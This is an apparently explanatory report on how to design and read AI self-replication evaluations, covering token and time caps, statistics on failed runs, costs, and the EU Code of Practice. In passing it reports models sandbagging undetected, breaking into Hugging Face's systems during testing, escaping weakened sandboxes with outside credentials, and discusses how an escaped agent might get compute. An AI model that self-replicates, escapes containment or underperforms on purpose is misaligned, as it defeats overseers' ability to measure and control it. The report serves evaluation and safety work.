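Even if R is above 1, a line that starts from one copy may die out by chance, because the first copy may be lost before it makes another. Let q be the probability that the line eventually dies out. This happens if the line from each of the first copy's own copies dies out too. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur at random times during a fixed period, then

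q = e^(R(q − 1)).

For R = 1.5, the solution is q = 0.42, so 42% of lines die out even though the average number of copies grows.

The Poisson distribution applies if all copies last equally long. If they face a constant risk of removal, some are removed almost at once and others last a long time. The probability of dying out is then 1/R, which is higher than in the Poisson case.

| R | Dies out if all copies last equally long | Dies out if the risk of removal is constant |
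|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 33% |

Evaluators therefore need to know how much lifetimes vary as well as their average. The number of starting copies also matters. With R = 1.5 and equal lifetimes, five separate lines would all die out only about 1% of the time if copies are lost independently. But if the copies all depend on one stolen password or one account with a model provider, a single change could remove them all.

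A short test can also make spread look more likely than it is. If R is 0.8, every line eventually dies out, but one copy still leads to an average of five in total, including itself. About one line in four would reach a third generation, as Palisade's chain did. That chain could therefore occur with an R below 1 as well as with rapid growth.

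## What can a failed capped test rule out?

Suppose all ten agents in the four-hour replication test had failed. The evaluator would know that none of them made a working copy within four hours. To conclude that the model cannot replicate, the evaluator would also have to assume that a capable agent, meaning one that would succeed eventually, would probably have done so in that time.

Let s be the chance that a capable agent succeeds within the cap. If the evaluator starts out thinking that the agent is as likely to be capable as not, the probability that it is capable after n independent failures is

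(1 − s)^n / (1 + (1 − s)^n).

| Chance that a capable agent succeeds within the cap | Probability of capability after 1 failure | After 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 47% |
| 5% | 49% | 37% |
| 30% | 41% | 3% |

Ten failures nearly rule out the capability if s is 30%, but they are weak evidence if s is 1%. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took more than five hours. Its s for a four-hour cap was therefore about zero, and any number of failures under that cap would have given the evaluator essentially no evidence about whether it could complete the task.

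A failed test provides no estimate of s. The evaluator needs a positive control, such as another agent or a skilled person who completes the same test within the cap. If no agent or person has passed within four hours, the cap may be too short. A successful control shows only that the task can be completed within the cap, and a slower model could still need more time.

### Two failures with the same score

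On The Last Ones, another of AISI's simulated networks, neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor Mythos Preview would have completed an attack under a cap of 10 million tokens. Mythos Preview's failure would not have ruled out success with more tokens, because it completed most of its attempts when allowed up to 100 million. Sonnet 4.5 had the same larger budget but still levelled off after a few steps, at what McFadyen and colleagues describe as an apparent "capability floor".

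Most of the evidence about Sonnet 4.5 comes from the step count. The study's five failed runs alone rule out only success rates above 45% (at 95% confidence, as in the calculations below).

Even so, Sonnet 4.5 failed on one network with one harness. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and regard their results as a lower bound on what models could do with more elaborate methods.

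### When a failure says something about the model

A success rate that rises and then levels off well before the token cap suggests that more tokens would not help. But a rate that has stayed at zero could still rise with more tokens. On The Last Ones, for example, the rate of complete attacks was zero at budgets below 30 million tokens. For a single hard task, the evaluator therefore has to check milestones or easier versions of the task to see whether progress has stopped.

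McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can also flatten because of another limit, such as a cap on turns or a timeout. With few runs, it can look flat by chance. If none of the agents still working advances during the last doubling of the budget, the true chance of advancing could be as high as 45% with five agents, or 6% with 50.

The reason each run ended also matters. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of runs ran out of tokens when agents received no feedback, compared with 13.2% when they did. The first figure probably includes agents that kept working after solving the task because nobody told them they had solved it. Most other runs ended because the agent repeated its answers, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the model judging repetition may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others. A stop for repetition is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it seems, especially since a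 restart sometimes helps a stuck agent make progress.

A model that fails at a necessary component of self-replication, however large its budget, cannot self-replicate. It is hard to find a component that is truly necessary. Every model failed RepliBench's identity check in 2025, and more tokens would probably not have changed that, but an agent can avoid the check by breaking into a machine instead of opening an account with a cloud provider. Every route to replication does require starting a working copy. If an agent had administrator access to a suitable machine, with the files already in place, and still could not start a copy at any budget, there would be a strong case that it could not replicate. In the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, a model from 2025 passed a harder version of this test in 22 of 32 attempts, so this argument cannot rule out replication by that model.

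The harness can also cause the failure. The same worm kept trying methods that had already failed until the researchers added rules to stop it, and a test with a plainer harness might have made the model look incapable. Evaluators can check for this by helping the agent past the step where it fails. OpenAI's 2024 replication tests of GPT-4o included starting an open-weight model on a cloud account, along with simplified versions that gave hints or covered only one part. GPT-4o scored 0% across 100 trials, although it completed some substeps. If the trials were alike, that rules out success rates above 3% under those conditions. The hints make it less likely that the agent was missing only one small piece.

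A larger token budget does not help if the agent isn't trying. Some models refuse replication tasks, and a model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sandbag without detection, but the tests largely instructed it to evade monitoring, so this is evidence of ability rather than inclination. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were in a test than any other recent Claude model. Evaluators can reduce refusals by testing a version of the model without safety training, but sandbagging is harder to exclude.

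### How developers use failed tests

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to avoid underestimating models among the features that developers' policies share. Readers can judge whether a test met that aim only if they know its limits. AISI found in March 2026 that some organisations reported token, turn, time and cost limits, but that the practice was inconsistent.

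OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-replication is not a separate category, so evidence about it would have to count towards one of these, most likely cybersecurity. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI's highest, for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for self-improvement.

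OpenAI treated uncertainty about the earlier GPT-6 Astra as a reason to add safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities. It then added safeguards before releasing the model. Under this standard, a developer can avoid the safeguards only by showing that the capability is absent, which an uninformative failure would not do.

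Help Net Security reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for the 5.2 models, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external tests and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. For the previous models, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Models' behaviour in those incidents counted for more than any failure to complete a task. Using several kinds of evidence makes the decision less dependent on one capped test, but also makes it harder to see how much weight a failed test carried.

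### What the EU's Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, lists self-replication as a capability that could create systemic risk and could cause people to lose control of a model.

Developers who sign the Code commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning work that brings out a model's full abilities. One example in the Code is "adapting test-time compute" (test-time compute is another name for inference compute). Developers also commit to giving evaluators enough computing power for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs", parallel runs and repeats. The Code doesn't specify a number of tokens or hours.

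It does offer a way to choose one. Evaluators should at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and test the model in the way they expect others to use it. For a worm that a criminal group releases, an evaluator can estimate what the group could spend. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that replicates by itself, because the budget depends on what the agent can earn, steal or use at its owner's expense.

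The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the official text of the same chapter, also requires "external validity", which means that test results should be a usable proxy for what the model would do outside the test. Developers can support this by documenting how the test differs from the real world. A four-hour cap on a process that may take four days is one such difference.

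Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests for most risks and methods. A week-long run would use a quarter of that time, and a set-up error could take up another quarter. Some testers have much less time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and shorter access before release are constraining evaluators.

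The Code lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one if the new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks and meets further conditions, so a misleading score for one model could affect how the next is judged. Two models can have the same score at a small budget and very different scores at a large one, since newer models generally gain more from extra tokens. The Code asks for a wide safety margin to cover measurement errors, but a margin based only on small-budget scores might not be wide enough.

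Developers vary in how fully they meet the elicitation requirement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to this comparison, at least one used flexible token limits in hacking tests and reported success over five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

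### Stating a budget with every result

Several researchers want evaluators to report curves instead of single scores. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, so readers can tell whether a model had levelled off or the cap stopped it. Brown makes the same case in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and argues that companies' safety frameworks should account for realistic use of large budgets.

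AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on "minimum informative budgets". A budget is informative if adding more compute no longer lets the model solve more tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* explains that a result would count as meaningful only at or above the minimum informative budget.

This works well for a large set of tasks of varying difficulty. It is harder to apply to a replication test with a single task, because the model's reach is zero until it first succeeds and would appear to have stopped growing at any budget too small for success. The evaluator could count milestones instead. Measuring reach in tokens also doesn't account for time spent waiting, so a replication test would need a minimum informative time as well. A run with 100 million tokens is still uninformative if it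 ends before a 22-hour file transfer finishes.

Any such budget would need regular revision. The Decoder reports that the length of tasks models can handle in AISI's hacking tests has been doubling every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, and every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. At the faster rate, task length would grow about 16-fold in six months. Older models also need occasional retesting with better harnesses, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

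Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that evaluators should include inference compute in the threat model, the description of who might cause harm and how. An attacker can try many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve an attack, and spend more on the attempts that look promising. A safety claim should therefore cover several levels of effort and state the conditions under which it holds. For example, an evaluator might write that the model failed to replicate in all 30 runs with a named harness, each capped at 50 million tokens and four days, rather than that it "cannot replicate". Projecting results beyond the tested budget is riskier, because forecasts of longer runs depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating performance to budget.

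Cerruti's argument is partly economic. An attacker who pays $168 per run and succeeds once in 100 runs spends $16,800 per success, so continuing is rational if a success is worth more than that. The first successful replication might also make later attempts cheaper, because the new copy's machine provides computing power.

However, an escaped agent would have a limited budget, since it would have to pay for its computing power or steal it. A test success that took billions of tokens might therefore be weak evidence of the real risk. AISI has also pointed out that attackers differ widely in the computing power they can get.

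The objection is reasonable for very large budgets, but the sums in current tests are small. *The "Bubble" of Risk*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that about $36 of computing time improved an agent's success on a hacking benchmark by over 40%. For its security rules, the EU's Code describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. At $168 each, €1 million would pay for thousands of runs.

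An agent on stolen hardware pays nothing for tokens, but the hardware limits how fast it can generate them. Suppose that a run uses 50 million tokens and the model generates 1% of them, or 500,000. Two used V100 graphics cards could generate these in about two hours, whereas the 15 linked TV boxes in Anthropic's study would need 15 days. A success that took 50 million tokens would therefore matter a great deal on the graphics cards and much less on the TV boxes. This difference is a good reason to state the budget and the assumed hardware, but it doesn't justify using one low cap for every scenario.

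### What longer tests cost

In AISI's hacking tests with a 50-million-token limit, runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. AISI's partner Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and paid less than $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few. AISI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168.

Newer models can cost more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If 1% of the tokens are written, a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $830 before any discount for re-reading the same text.

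Zero Energy's median cost divided by its median length of 15.4 hours is about $11 an hour, or $1,800 for a week. The runs of Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark cost $6 and $18 an hour, which would come to about $1,000 and $3,000 for a week. These figures are for a single agent, and copies that also use a paid model would add to the cost.

Repeating a test run costs more than lengthening it. The table shows how many runs must all fail before an evaluator can rule out a given success rate with 95% confidence, and how much those runs cost.

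| Success rate to rule out | Failed runs needed | At $10 per run | At $168 per run | At $1,800 per week-long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 9 | $90 | $1,500 | $16,000 |
| 10% or more | 29 | $290 | $4,900 | $52,000 |
| 3% or more | 99 | $990 | $17,000 | $178,000 |
| 1% or more | 299 | $3,000 | $50,000 | $538,000 |

Each bound applies only to runs of the same length under the same conditions. Failing 299 short runs does not rule out a 1% chance of success in a week-long run.

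AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget based on the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high for very small budgets, where agents rarely succeed, then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that are unlikely to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attacker might spend, but it can be a bad cap for a safety test. In AISI's example, a larger budget raises a model's success rate from 5% to 30%, but also raises the tokens used per success from 40 million to as many as 167 million. A test capped at the smaller budget would miss most of what the model can do.

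People may cost more than tokens. Keeping one person on duty throughout a week-long test takes 168 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, this costs $16,800, about nine times the cost of one week-long run. Parallel runs can share staff, so with 15 runs at once, staffing would cost about $1,100 per run. Automated monitoring could reduce this further. For example, OpenAI monitors all internal work in which Astra models use tools, and its system alerts people who can stop a run.

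Containment adds costs that are harder to estimate. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. An agent without internet access cannot apply for a real cloud account, so evaluators have to simulate a cloud provider, including realistic delays.

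Models still look for ways out of their sandboxes. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These rates would be much lower in a well-built sandbox, but an agent has more time to find a gap in a week than in an afternoon.

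Developers can already run agents for this long. Anthropic had more than 1,000 agents work for eight days on a prototype operating system as a demonstration, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A week-long replication test with a few agents would need much less computing power but stronger containment.

### Getting more from a limited budget

With 960 hours of agent time, an evaluator could do 240 four-hour runs or ten four-day runs. If all 240 short runs failed, they would rule out a success rate above about 1.2% within four hours. If all ten long runs failed, they would rule out only success rates above 26%, but over four days instead of four hours. The long runs are the better choice if replication might take more than a few hours. If the model had a 30% chance of success in four days, ten long runs would include at least one success 97%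 of the time, while the short runs might all fail.

If evaluators save the state of unfinished runs, they can compromise by continuing only some of them. In the original example, the ten runs took 31 hours of agent time. Continuing all five unfinished runs to four days would take up to 460 more hours, while continuing two would take up to 184.

To estimate a success rate, the evaluator should choose those two at random. Choosing the most promising runs is more likely to reveal a success, which may matter more in a safety test, but it reveals little about the other three. With only two runs, the success rate among unfinished runs could still be as high as 78% even if both failed.

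A saved state has to include every machine in the test, the simulated services and the agent's record. Otherwise, when the test resumes, the agent's logins may no longer work or a file transfer may have vanished. Sonthalia and colleagues used fresh starts, which mix the effect of more tokens with ordinary variation between runs. Continuing from a saved state avoids this. The evaluator can also start several continuations from the same point, and if they all get stuck there, bad luck is a less likely explanation.

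An agent that expects to have four hours may skip work that helps only later, such as arranging for a copy to restart after a fault. Telling the agent in its initial instructions that the run may last four days would make the first four hours more representative of a longer run, even if the evaluator continues only some of the runs.

Testers can replace some of the waiting by introducing faults on purpose. If an agent recovered from 20 such faults in an afternoon, its recovery rate for them would be at least 86%, again with 95% confidence. At a rate of 86%, it would survive seven such faults in a row only 35% of the time, so showing that a copy could last for months would take many more trials.

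Failure is quicker to establish. If a copy stayed down after each of the 20 faults, the evaluator could rule out a recovery rate above 14% that same afternoon. The agent must have had enough time beforehand to prepare for the faults, or the test would again measure the effect of the cap.
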